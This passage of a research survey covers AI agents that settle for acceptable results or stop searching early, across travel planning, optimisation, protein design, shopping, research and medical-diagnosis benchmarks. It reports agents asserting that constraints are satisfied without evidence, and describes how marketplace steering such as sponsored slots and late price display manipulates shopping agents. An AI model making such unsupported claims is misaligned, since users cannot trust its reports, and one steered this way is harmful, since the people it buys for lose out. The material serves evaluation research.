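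Agents can also spend their budget too fast. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. The agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, so by the time it began testing one at a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

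## Settling for acceptable results in design and optimisation tasks

An agent can meet every requirement of a design task and still submit something much worse than it could have found. The shortfall is easiest to measure when researchers can compute the best possible answer, or at least a limit that no answer can beat.

### Acceptable plans and good plans

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) contains 281 travel-planning tasks of this kind. A simulated user, played by GPT-5, asks for a trip to a US national park and reveals further requirements as the conversation goes on. The agent searches a database with more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers, then recommends specific bookings. The user also states an objective, such as the lowest total price or as many items as possible from a wish list, so the agent has no reason to think any acceptable plan will do.

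In one task, the user wants a four-day trip by air from New York to Yosemite, on any dates in August 2025, for less than $1,500. The hotel must have at least 2.5 stars and be within 90 minutes' drive of the airport, and the flight must have wifi. 1,800 combinations of flight and hotel meet these requirements, and the cheapest costs $1,160.50. An agent that took the first acceptable combination could overspend by almost $340.

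Qin and colleagues used exhaustive search to find every acceptable plan for each task, which let them calculate two rates. The *feasibility rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent's plan meets every hard constraint. The *optimality rate* is the share in which the plan also ranks in the top A% of acceptable plans by the user's objective, where A is usually 5 or 10.

The reported gap between how often models produce an acceptable plan and how often they produce one of the best plans is about 20 percentage points for all the models tested, but its size depends on the cutoff for "best". Over five runs of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an acceptable plan in 67.9% of tasks. Its plan was in the top 20% in 52.6% of tasks, the top 10% in 40.5% and the top 5% in 33.7%, so the gap ranged from 15 to 34 points.

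An agent that picked acceptable plans at random would land in the top 10% about one time in ten. About 60% of Claude Sonnet 4's acceptable plans were in the top 10%, so the model was clearly selecting for better plans and not just taking whatever passed. But the top 10% is a generous standard when many plans are acceptable. For the Yosemite trip it contains 180 combinations, so an agent asked for the cheapest trip could succeed with one that has 179 cheaper alternatives.

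Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, set a stricter standard. Their 107 tasks come from operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as delivery routes and staff schedules. An agent has 45 minutes to write a program, which then has five minutes to compute a plan. A hidden validator gives zero to any plan that breaks a hard constraint. If the plan is feasible, its quality score on most tasks is

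q = ½ × (1 + g / W)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here g is the plan's improvement over a reference solution, which is negative if the plan is worse, and W is the distance from the reference to a proven limit. A plan that matches the reference scores 0.5, and a plan needs more than 0.4 to pass. Suppose the reference costs $1,000 and no valid plan can cost less than $950. A plan then passes only if it costs less than $1,010, and from $1,050 upwards its quality score is zero. A feasible plan can therefore fail with a cost only 1% above the reference.

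The best of the 14 combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 35.5% of the tasks. The published rates for five of the models correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Model | Feasible plan | Passed | Feasible but not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 37 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49 | 28 | 21 |

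GPT-5.4 failed 69 tasks, and in 46 of them it had no feasible plan. Settling for an acceptable plan can therefore explain at most a third of its failures.

### Why the plans fall short

Qin and colleagues attribute most of the gap in travel planning to too little searching. They measured *search effort*, the number of distinct tool calls that ran correctly, and *search yield*, the number of distinct bookable offers those calls returned. Stronger models had more of both. Faulty tool calls can't explain the gap, since they made up less than 2% of calls for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models.

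In one pair of conversations, for example, the user wanted the cheapest five-day trip to Yellowstone on any dates in August. Claude Sonnet 4 searched two dates, 5 and 12 August, and gave no reason for choosing them. GPT-5 sampled dates from the beginning, middle and end of the month and favoured midweek departures, which were cheaper on average in this database.

But a longer search helps only if the agent can use what it finds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct calls on a task, and when it did, it was less likely to produce a plan in the top 5%. Harder tasks may need more calls, which could explain some of that drop. When the model could also write and run Python programs, it often made more than 30 calls and still did well, and its optimality rate for the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%.

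Code probably helps for two reasons. First, a program can store all the prices and sort them, so the model doesn't have to read each list of offers and keep track of the cheapest combination as the conversation grows. Second, a program can loop over every date in August, even if the second date turns up an offer well under the limit. Because the agent decides how widely to search before it sees any offers, an early acceptable one is less likely to end the search. In *AlgoWorlds*, agents usually had enough information to find the best answer but failed to work it out, and code might help with that problem too.

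Asking the agent to double-check its answer did not reliably help. Some simulated users were suspicious and asked for a second look without saying what might be wrong. GPT-5's plans were in the top 5% for 52.4% of suspicious users and 55.6% of trusting ones, and none of the seven models showed a significant difference between the two groups. The request may fail because an agent can satisfy it by rereading its existing plan instead of searching for another.

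In the operations research tasks, by contrast, the main problem was modelling errors, such as a missed business rule. Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by the first thing that went wrong, and 54.8% had errors of this kind. Agents that ran longer or cost more did not reliably pass more tasks. In one production-planning task, GPT-5.4's plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks but exceeded a limit on Tuesday's chicken production. Its reported score was higher than any valid plan could reach, which should have been a warning. Searching for a higher score does not help an agent that has left out a constraint.

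Still, repeated attempts produced good plans for many more tasks. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the benchmark three times. It passed an average of 27.1% of tasks per run, but it passed 47 of the 107 tasks (43.9%) at least once and only 14 in all three runs. Someone who ran the agent three times and kept the best plan for each task could come close to 43.9% if they could recognise which plans broke a constraint.

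Another comparison suggests that extra work helps when it changes the search. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 written guidance from operations research experts and compared its results with unguided runs. With guidance, eight tasks went from fail to pass and twelve went from pass to fail. On the eight tasks that improved, the agent ran about 13 more commands and made 1.4 more attempts to solve the problem than it did without guidance. On the twelve that got worse, it ran fewer than two extra commands. This is only a correlation in 20 tasks, with one run per condition.

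One of the losses, on a task to choose improvements to a city's cycling network, looks very much like premature commitment. Without guidance, the agent let its solver run for 257 seconds and found the optimal plan. With guidance, it limited the solver to about 60 seconds, fell back on a rougher method and lost 18.6% of the possible score. One of the gains came from a better formulation. The unguided agent gave its solver 912 options, and the solver stopped while its best plan could still have been 13.2% from the optimum. The guided agent first discarded options that could not be part of a best plan, which left 184 patterns, and the solver finished in 8.4 seconds.

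### When the first design is already the cheapest

The share of runs that end with the first candidate can be high because agents settle or because the first candidate is very good, so it does not measure settling directly.

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, had agents plan power systems for eight regions, including Texas, South Africa and Brazil, in 2023, 2030 and 2035. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked both as a single agent and as a team of agents with different roles, for 96 runs under a loose limit on carbon emissions. The agent decides which technologies the plan may use and how much of each, how many hours of storage the batteries provide, and whether to strengthen local power lines. An optimisation program then finds the cheapest set of investments and hourly operations within the limits the agent set. A second program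 checks whether typical local networks can carry the resulting power. The harness keeps the cheapest design that passes, so an agent can't lose a good design by continuing to search.

In 56 of the 96 runs, the agent selected the first design it assessed. In 35 runs, it improved on its first accepted design. In the other five, the first design failed and the agent stopped at the first one that passed. The agent assessed a median of three designs per run.

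The figure of 56 doesn't prove that these agents stopped too soon. Every run begins with a default design that allows every available technology, up to its maximum amount, so the optimiser has already returned the cheapest of a vast number of possible plans. Adding a restriction can't lower the cost by more than the solver's small margin of error, because every plan that satisfies the restriction was already available. To save money, the agent has to change something the optimiser doesn't control, such as battery duration.

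The default design passed the checks in 17 of the 24 combinations of region and year, which account for 68 runs. Agents kept the default in 56 of these runs and found a design that was at most 0.483% cheaper in the other 12. In 46 of the 56 runs, they tested a total of 99 alternatives before stopping, and none was cheaper. In the other ten, all on Claude Opus 5.5, the agents submitted the default without testing anything else. All four runs on each of those problems ended with the same annual cost, so skipping the tests made no visible difference.

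Other runs did miss savings by stopping early. For the grid covering much of the central United States in 2035, the two teams each tested two alternatives and kept the default, which cost $53.22 billion a year. GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone, assessed 11 designs and found one that cost $52.96 billion, or $257 million less a year.

The five runs that stopped at their first passing design after an initial failure are the closest match to the pattern this report examines. Compared with the cheapest design from any run on the same problem, their extra annual costs were:

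| Region and year | Runs that stopped at the first passing design | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023 | 3 | $37,000 each |
| South Africa, 2035 | 1 | $105 million |
| Texas, 2035 | 1 | $805 million |

The New York difference is smaller than the solver's margin of error, while the Texas difference is about 1% of the total cost. These are modelled costs from a single run in each condition, so they can't show how often such losses occur. But the same stopping behaviour was harmless on one problem and expensive on another, and the agent could not have known which from a passing result.

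Further search also turned up 36 designs, across 16 runs, that were cheaper than one the agent already had but failed the local network check. In one Texas run, removing a planned line upgrade cut the cost by 0.22% but left the local network with too little voltage for three hours of the year. If the harness had evaluated designs only by cost, a longer search would have made the result worse.

### How thoroughly agents evaluate protein designs

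In the electricity study, the optimiser did most of the comparing. An agent that designs proteins has to compare more results itself, because the design software gives a different result each time and the agent needs several scores to tell which results are promising.

Kim and Romero (2026) studied this in *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, using 76 tasks chosen by experts. Their benchmark, BioDesignBench, covers five families of protein, including antibodies and enzymes. Each task requires either a new protein or a change to an existing one. The agents worked with 17 software tools, and Kim and Romero measured the agents' approach from records of their tool calls.

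A run can earn up to 100 points. The quality of the designs, as predicted by software, counts for 35. Choosing suitable tools counts for 20, and running them in a sensible order, with checks and revisions, counts for 15. Feasibility, diversity and novelty count for the other 30. A panel of three language models awards 28 of the 100 points, and fixed calculations determine the rest.

Each of the four agents worked in two modes. Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench Leaderboard* describes the unguided mode as one with separate tools, while the guided mode offers ready-made workflows that combine them. The results page, Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench*, gives these average scores:

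| Agent or baseline | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Human "oracle" | 74.8 | |
| Human expert | 61.2 | |
| Fixed pipeline | 54.2 | |

DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 beat the fixed pipeline, a program that follows a predetermined procedure, and DeepSeek V3 came within a point of the human expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at nearly everything, so its runs provide little evidence about stopping. Newer models may well behave differently from the four models tested.

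Kim and Romero found that the agents generated candidate structures about as often as experts did but used scoring tools only about 14% as intensively. The agents also rarely compared alternatives and stopped exploring too early. An agent that generates 20 designs but properly evaluates only a few wastes much of the work of generating them, because it has little basis for choosing among the 20.

Guidance brought the agents' choice of tools closer to the expert's but did not make them evaluate each candidate more thoroughly. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 9 points and changed the other agents' scores by less than 2. The structured prompt in *INFERENCEBENCH* likewise left the search too narrow.

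Runs that used more kinds of evaluation on each candidate scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68 across 836 results. That total equals 76 tasks times the 11 average scores in the table, so the calculation seems to include the many runs that failed. A run that breaks down early will probably evaluate little and score badly, which would produce a correlation even if extra evaluation didn't improve the scores of runs that worked.

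### What enforced evaluation changed

Romero Lab tested the effect of evaluation directly by rerunning 18 of the tasks under different instructions. In the *forced depth* condition, the agent had to evaluate every candidate with at least three categories of metric. In a control condition, it did about as much computing but used a narrow range of metrics. The human expert also did a version with narrow evaluation.

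| Participant and condition | Total | Tool choice (of 20) | Order and checking (of 15) | Design quality (of 35) | Diversity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, ordinary | 58.7 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3, forced depth | 68.1 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3, narrow | 56.4 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5, ordinary | 46.8 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, forced depth | 62.7 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
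| GPT-5, narrow | 61.5 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| Human expert, ordinary | 56.7 | 18.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| Human expert, narrow | 55.1 | 18.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 0.6 |

Forced depth raised DeepSeek V3's score by 9.3 points and GPT-5's by 15.9. Romero Lab concludes that the gain comes from the variety of evaluation, not the amount of computing. DeepSeek V3's results fit that explanation, because its score fell by 2.3 points in the control condition. GPT-5's score rose by 14.7 points in the control condition, which fits the explanation much less well. Almost any instruction to evaluate more may have been enough to improve GPT-5's score.

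More seriously, the designs themselves did not improve. DeepSeek V3's quality score was 16.1 with and without forced depth, and GPT-5's fell slightly, from 15.4 to 15.0. Tool choice, order and checking account for 6.1 of DeepSeek V3's 9.3 extra points and 15.5 of GPT-5's 15.9. The rubric gives points for using suitable tools of different kinds, so an agent that follows an instruction to use more kinds of evaluation tool will earn some of those points even if it doesn't find a better protein.

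Kim and Romero conclude that the agents' limitations are behavioural rather than a fundamental lack of capability. The experiment supports this for evaluation, because both agents evaluated more thoroughly when they had to. The experiment is much weaker evidence that shallow evaluation had been making their designs worse. On these 18 tasks, both agents' ordinary designs even had higher predicted quality than the human expert's, though laboratory tests might rank them differently.

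Better evaluation can improve a result only if the agent uses it to reject a weak candidate or generate new ones. The diversity score, which depends on how many designs the agent produces and how different they are, barely changed for DeepSeek V3 and fell for GPT-5. The agents may just have measured the same kinds of candidate more carefully. In *RoboBuilder* too, agents in failed runs needed a different idea more than further work on the one they had.

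More iterations don't guarantee success either. A much larger iteration budget was not enough in VibeProteinBench, another protein-design benchmark. Anthropic had better results in a 2026 campaign to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. The prompt's protocol asked for 30 ranked designs per target, and 14 of the 15 targets yielded binders.

An agent asked for 30 ranked designs can't stop at its first passing candidate, and it has to compare the designs to rank them. Testing 30 designs also makes success more likely, even without any comparison. If each design had an independent 10% chance of working, testing all 30 would produce at least one binder about 96% of the time, compared with 10% for a single design. The number of successful targets therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of comparing designs from the effect of testing more of them.

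## Stopping early in shopping, research and medical diagnosis

Agents that design robots or proteins generate their own candidates. An agent that shops, researches a question or diagnoses a patient depends on options and evidence from elsewhere, so if it stops early, it may never see the options or evidence that matter most.

### A marketplace with and without steering

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces for purchases ranging from laptops to holiday lodging. In each of 52 tasks, a user states requirements, such as a price under $1,000, and preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Each task's catalogue has about 70 products. Exactly one meets every requirement and is the best on every preference, so the agent never has to trade one preference against another.

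Each task has two versions. In the *matched control*, the marketplace lists products in a neutral order and promotes none of them. In the steered version, it promotes six randomly chosen products, which never include the best one. It lists them first as sponsored results, with discount labels and popularity badges. It can also show part of a price only on the product page, or add steps to other choices. Both versions have the same catalogue and prices, and everything the marketplace displays is true, so any difference in what agents buy comes from the presentation.

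Agents running on five models bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was least affected, falling from 91.0% to 53.8% at low reasoning effort. Agents bought one of the six favoured products in 1.3% of control runs and 62.8% of steered runs. Li and colleagues scored each purchase from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best product and 0 is one that breaks a requirement or barely meets them all. Wrong purchases in steered runs averaged about 0.11, so they were on average much worse than the best product.

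The agents could take up to 250 steps, and no run reached that limit. Every run therefore ended by the agent's own decision.

To find out which kinds of steering matter most, Li and colleagues switched them on one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, with 60 runs each on 20 general-retail tasks:

| Steering | Runs that bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored results | 63.3% |
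| Ranking that favours some products | 75.0% |
| Full price shown late | 83.3% |
| Preselected add-ons and bundles | 90.0% |
| Discount labels | 93.3% |
| Extra steps for other choices | 95.0% |
| Badges and prominent ratings | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and popularity messages | 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The two largest effects came from the mechanisms that control what the agent sees first. Scarcity messages, which push human shoppers to hurry, changed the outcome of only one run in 60.

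### Why the order of options matters

If an agent buys the first product on a list that meets the user's requirements, and 40 products qualify, whoever sorts the list can make the agent buy any of the 40 by putting it first. The user's preferences among the 40 have no effect on the choice.

An agent that compares everything on the first page before buying is harder to steer, but the seller still chooses what goes on that page. If a catalogue lists 2,112 products in random order, 24 to a page, the cheapest product on the first page will on average be among the cheapest 4% of the catalogue, so an agent seeking the lowest price loses little by stopping there. If the seller fills the first page with the 24 most expensive products, the cheapest of them still costs at least as much as anything on the later pages. The reservation-value rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that candidates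 arrive as independent draws.

Li and colleagues tested a catalogue of exactly this size in five harder tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. The agent bought the best product in 90% of control runs. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

The agent was capable of searching further. The best product is never on the first page of the default order, so in the control runs the agent must have opened more pages, sorted the list or filtered it. It had the same options in the steered version. These runs are among the clearest examples of premature commitment in the studies so far, because the agent had a valid candidate, plenty of budget and 87 unopened pages of alternatives. However, they come from one model and only five tasks.

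Seeing a product first may also change how the agent judges it. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot and left everything else unchanged. When the product was in its normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened its page in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence affects how agents treat a product after they have seen it. But agents that saw the product early may instead have stopped before finding anything better, and the visit counts can't rule this out.

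Some wrong purchases had other causes. When a request in the large catalogue stated two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, GPT-5.6 Sol usually acted as though the first one mattered more. Among the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed. In a separate test, where the only steering was to show one product's full price late, GPT-5.6 Terra made 35 wrong purchases in 60 runs, all of that product. An agent that makes these mistakes can find the best product and still reject it, so searching longer would not be enough.

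### What made shopping agents search further

On the 20 retail tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its optimal purchases in the steered marketplace from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%. But the 50 failures on the large catalogue happened at high effort. More reasoning seems to help an agent compare the products it has found, but it can't help with products on pages the agent never opens. With 70 products, the agent may find most of them anyway.

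Li and colleagues then built CAVEAT-Harness, which adds a written specification and a verification tool. Before browsing, the model writes down the user's requirements, preferences and stated priorities, and this specification stays fixed for the whole run. Before buying, the agent can call the verification tool, which requires proof that the agent has covered the available options. For example, the agent has to quote the total number of results from the page. It also has to resolve any missing or conflicting facts that could change the choice.

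With this harness, GPT-5.6 Terra made the optimal purchase 66.7% of the time on the retail tasks, up from 11.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 80.0% of the time on the large catalogue, up from zero. A prompt with the same advice, including a warning not to commit to the first acceptable option, raised the rates to only 30.0% on the retail tasks and 13.3% on the large catalogue. Agents with the prompt took 1.9 times as many steps as ordinary agents, and agents with the harness took 2.3 times as many, so extra work alone explains little of the difference in results. On the large catalogue, the rate was 66.7% with only the verification tool and 6.7% with only the written specification.

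The tool probably works because agents can't meet its requirements by rereading the first page. Li and colleagues also saw agents search more widely before calling the tool, apparently to prepare for the call. The large-catalogue figures come from 15 runs per condition, so 80.0% means 12 successes.

A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded in only 4.2% of runs with the harness, which gave explicit instructions. Li and colleagues trained it on successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate simulated shop, then on GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections of Qwen's actions in the laptop tasks. The trained model, CAVEAT-27B, succeeded in 22.9% of runs on other types of product, also with the harness.

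### Claims that later evidence contradicts

A research agent accepts many claims before it writes its report, and each one can influence what it searches for next. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) calls a commitment premature if the agent accepts a claim that later evidence from the same run invalidates.

They calculate belief in a claim as

σ(β₀ + S − C)

where S adds up the supporting evidence, with each piece weighted by its strength and the reliability of its source, and C does the same for contradicting evidence. The constant β₀ sets the starting belief, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. An accepted claim counts as invalidated if a later source with a reliability of at least 0.75 contradicts it with a strength of at least 0.6, and belief in the claim ends up below 0.5.

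This definition relies on hindsight. If a surprising source later overturns a claim, the commitment counts as premature even if the agent had excellent grounds for it. An agent that accepts a false claim and immediately stops researching never finds the contradiction, so the measure misses the research equivalent of stopping on page 1.

Abaskohi and colleagues built a control system, DeepRewind, on top of an existing open-source research agent. It first tries to prevent bad commitments with a gate. Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o estimates how sharply the claim would narrow the competing explanations (κ), how much contrary evidence it would set aside (λ) and how much work it would take to undo (γ). It also estimates the chance that planned searches would expose an error (T). All four lie between 0 and 1, and the gate calculates

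risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − T)

It blocks the claim if the risk is above 0.35, or if there is substantial evidence on both sides. Suppose κ, λ and γ average 0.8. If later searches have a 50% chance of exposing an error, the risk is 0.4 and the agent has to wait. If that chance is 75%, the risk is 0.2 and the agent can go ahead.

In one DeepRewind example, the question is whether new nuclear plants or renewables with storage can better support net-zero electricity grids by 2050. Based on the evidence so far, renewables have a probability of 0.62 and a mix that includes nuclear has a probability of 0.38. DeepRewind recommends waiting and searching for evidence on extreme weather and long-term storage.

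DeepRewind can withdraw a claim it has already accepted if new evidence invalidates it. The system keeps a graph of which evidence supports each claim and which plans and draft passages depend on it. When it withdraws a claim, it also removes any justification that served only that claim and marks the dependent plans and passages as out of date. It keeps every finding that has independent support. In the energy example, a draft paragraph recommending renewables would need rewriting, but the evidence on costs and reliability would remain.

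Tests with GPT-4o as the research agent separated the two parts. Recall here is the share of a benchmark's reference findings that appear in the agent's report:

| Version | Premature commitments | Recall on DRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Rollback only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Gate only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Gate and rollback | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Rollback barely improves the results in the first column because, by definition, a claim that the system accepts and later withdraws still counts as premature. The second column is a fairer test, and rollback achieved more than half of the gate's improvement there.

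Across four models and two benchmarks, the full system raised recall by an average of 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1. These gains are useful, and runs took only 14% longer. The rate of premature commitments fell by more than half, but the agent still missed about 80% of the reference findings, so most of the misses must have had other causes. Abaskohi and colleagues also had no independent way to check GPT-4o's risk estimates, and they chose the best-performing of a few settings.

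### Answers with unchecked constraints

A research agent can also stop without confirming that its answer fits the question. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three independent constraints in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*. They found that search agents often treat such a question as settled while some constraints remain unverified, which they call *illusory completion*.

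To diagnose it, they had a model keep a ledger for each run. For every candidate and constraint, the ledger records what the search results show (satisfied, refuted or unknown) and what the agent believes. Ko and colleagues illustrate four failure patterns with a question that has several constraints, to which the agent answers "Drake":

- *Bare assertion*: the agent claims that Drake meets the second constraint, although it has found no evidence.
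- *Overlooked refutation*: a search result shows that he fails the third constraint, and the agent doesn't react.
- *Stagnation*: the agent repeats similar searches that add nothing new, then gives up on the open constraints.
- *Premature exit*: the agent answers without ever considering the fourth constraint.

Justin Bieber and The Weeknd also met the first constraint, but the agent never followed them up.

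An answer is *underverified* if at least one constraint lacks supporting evidence. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent in the study, gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions, and more than a third of those answers were correct.

The remedy, LiveLedger, updates the evidence half of the ledger after every search and shows it to the agent. It improved all three agents that Ko and colleagues tried it on, though by very different amounts:

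| Agent | Accuracy | With LiveLedger | Underverified answers | With LiveLedger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 50.7% | 76.3% | 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 41.4% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |

gpt-oss-120b improved the most. Its accuracy rose 11.6 points, its underverified answers fell 26.5 points, and its premature exits fell from 60% of runs to 33%. The strongest agent barely changed, and bare assertions rose by 5.6 and 7.9 points in the other two. An agent shown a list of unverified constraints may search for the missing evidence or just declare the constraints satisfied.

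Ko and colleagues also forced gpt-oss-120b to keep searching without a ledger. The average run grew from about 44 turns to 71, but accuracy rose only to 41.3%. The share of underverified answers fell to 52.9%, almost as far as with LiveLedger, because the agent spent much of the extra time confirming answers that were already right. The number of new candidates per turn fell from 0.24 to 0.10, whereas with LiveLedger it rose to 0.29 in runs of about 42 turns.

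Ko and colleagues are only partly right to take the higher rate as a sign of broader exploration. Multiplying the average rate by the average run length gives about 11 candidates per run for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b agent, 7 with forced searching and 12 with LiveLedger. LiveLedger made Tongyi DeepResearch more efficient, cutting its average run from 48 turns to 17, but by the same rough calculation the agent looked at 7 candidates per run instead of 13.

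### Premature closure in medicine

In medicine, *premature closure* means committing to a diagnosis or a plan before gathering enough information. A closely related error, *search satisficing*, means stopping the search once one plausible explanation is found. Studies of human doctors had described both errors long before anyone tested language models for them.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,050 published case reports to test when models commit to a diagnosis. A model sees ten possible diagnoses and then receives the evidence one item at a time, about 26 items per case. After each item, it either waits or gives a final answer. Three other models independently marked the earliest point at which the evidence singles out the correct diagnosis, and the benchmark includes only cases on which all three agreed. On average, that point comes after about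 21 items.

The test has no penalty for waiting, but many of the nine models answered too early. Early answers ranged from 15.8% of cases for Kimi K2.5 to 99.1% for the small model Qwen3-8B. When an early answer was wrong, Feng and colleagues showed the model all the evidence up to the sufficient point. With this evidence, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. In many of the errors, therefore, the model could recognise the right diagnosis but had stopped before seeing the evidence for it.

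This comparison used a fresh conversation that did not contain the model's earlier answer, so it doesn't show that a model would abandon a diagnosis it had already given. A second experiment was closer to a real run. Whenever a model tried to answer before the evidence was sufficient, the software blocked the attempt, deleted it from the conversation and supplied the next item. After that point, the model could answer or keep waiting. In cases where models had originally answered too early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. A real harness couldn't use this rule directly, because the rule requires knowing in advance when the evidence becomes sufficient.

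Reasoning made the problem worse here. With reasoning switched on, seven of the models answered too early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of early answers from 24.6% to 97.3% and lowered the accuracy of its answers from 70.5% to 28.5%. More reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in the steered marketplace, so it is not a general remedy for stopping early. The models and tasks differ too much to explain the contrast with confidence, but reasoning after every item may strengthen a model's commitment to the leading diagnosis.

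Some models had the opposite problem: Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave no answer in roughly a third of cases. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no answer in 59.8% of cases and answered too early in only 11.3%. About 85% of the answers it did give were correct, but its overall accuracy was 34.2% because the test counts a missing answer as a failure.

Feng and colleagues designed a harness to correct both faults. It gives the model reference notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. When the model proposes a diagnosis, a second call to the same model reviews the evidence, and the software checks that every quotation appears in the patient's record. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 85.3%, mostly because it now answered in over 90% of cases. Four other models gained 12.0 to 25.5 points. Accuracy fell by 9.0 to 14.5 points without the reference notes and by 3.5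 to 9.0 points without the review. Removing the notes also sharply increased early answers in four of the five models, for example from 15.0% to 47.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the notes' medical knowledge from the benefit of fewer early answers.

### Evidence the agent has to request

In real medicine, doctors usually have to seek out evidence. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request each test result or piece of history. Every case had three rounds, from the first visit to the long-term treatment plan.

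Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last. Several requested only one or two items in the last round, so they did not obtain genetic results critical for choosing a treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information were also more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is failing to seek information. The evidence is suggestive, but a more capable model would probably ask better questions and also interpret the results better, which would produce the same correlation. The benchmark also ended a case after too many wrong requests, which may have taught models to ask for less. Search satisficing and premature closure were among the most common errors in the models' written reasoning. The researchers found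 errors in only 8.8% of the reasoning records, but a record that reads well can still omit a test the model should have requested.

Models can be much less accurate at diagnosis when they have to gather the information themselves. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a benchmark in which models question a simulated patient, request examinations and order tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 35% of cases when it gathered the information itself and 69% when it received everything at once; for DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 23% and 61%. Early stopping accounts for some of this gap, but the models also fixated on their first idea and ordered unnecessary tests. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

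### Failing to abstain

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice medical questions with the correct option removed. The instructions allowed the models to abstain if no option was right. Depending on the model, they still chose a wrong answer 55% to 81% of the time on one question set and 53% to 82% on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often.

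Handler and colleagues measured failure to abstain, though they call it premature closure. The model already has all the information it will get, and there is no valid answer to find. A model could be poor at rejecting bad options but thorough when it can order tests, or the reverse.

Another part of the study used realistic health conversations and is closer to early stopping, because the model could have asked a question. When the user left out important details and nothing suggested danger, models gave specific guidance without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases. When details were missing but there were signs of urgency, that range fell to 5% to 36%. The models seem to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

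A prompt that encouraged abstaining reduced wrong selections on the unanswerable multiple-choice questions from about 70% to 48% on average. Four of the five models lost only about one point of accuracy on answerable questions. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost noticeably more accuracy on the answerable ones.

### When a prompt to wait goes too far

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 anonymised clinical notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. A model reads each note in up to five sections, starting with the symptoms at admission. After each section it can diagnose, ask for more information or abstain. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, and judged that some notes never justified one.

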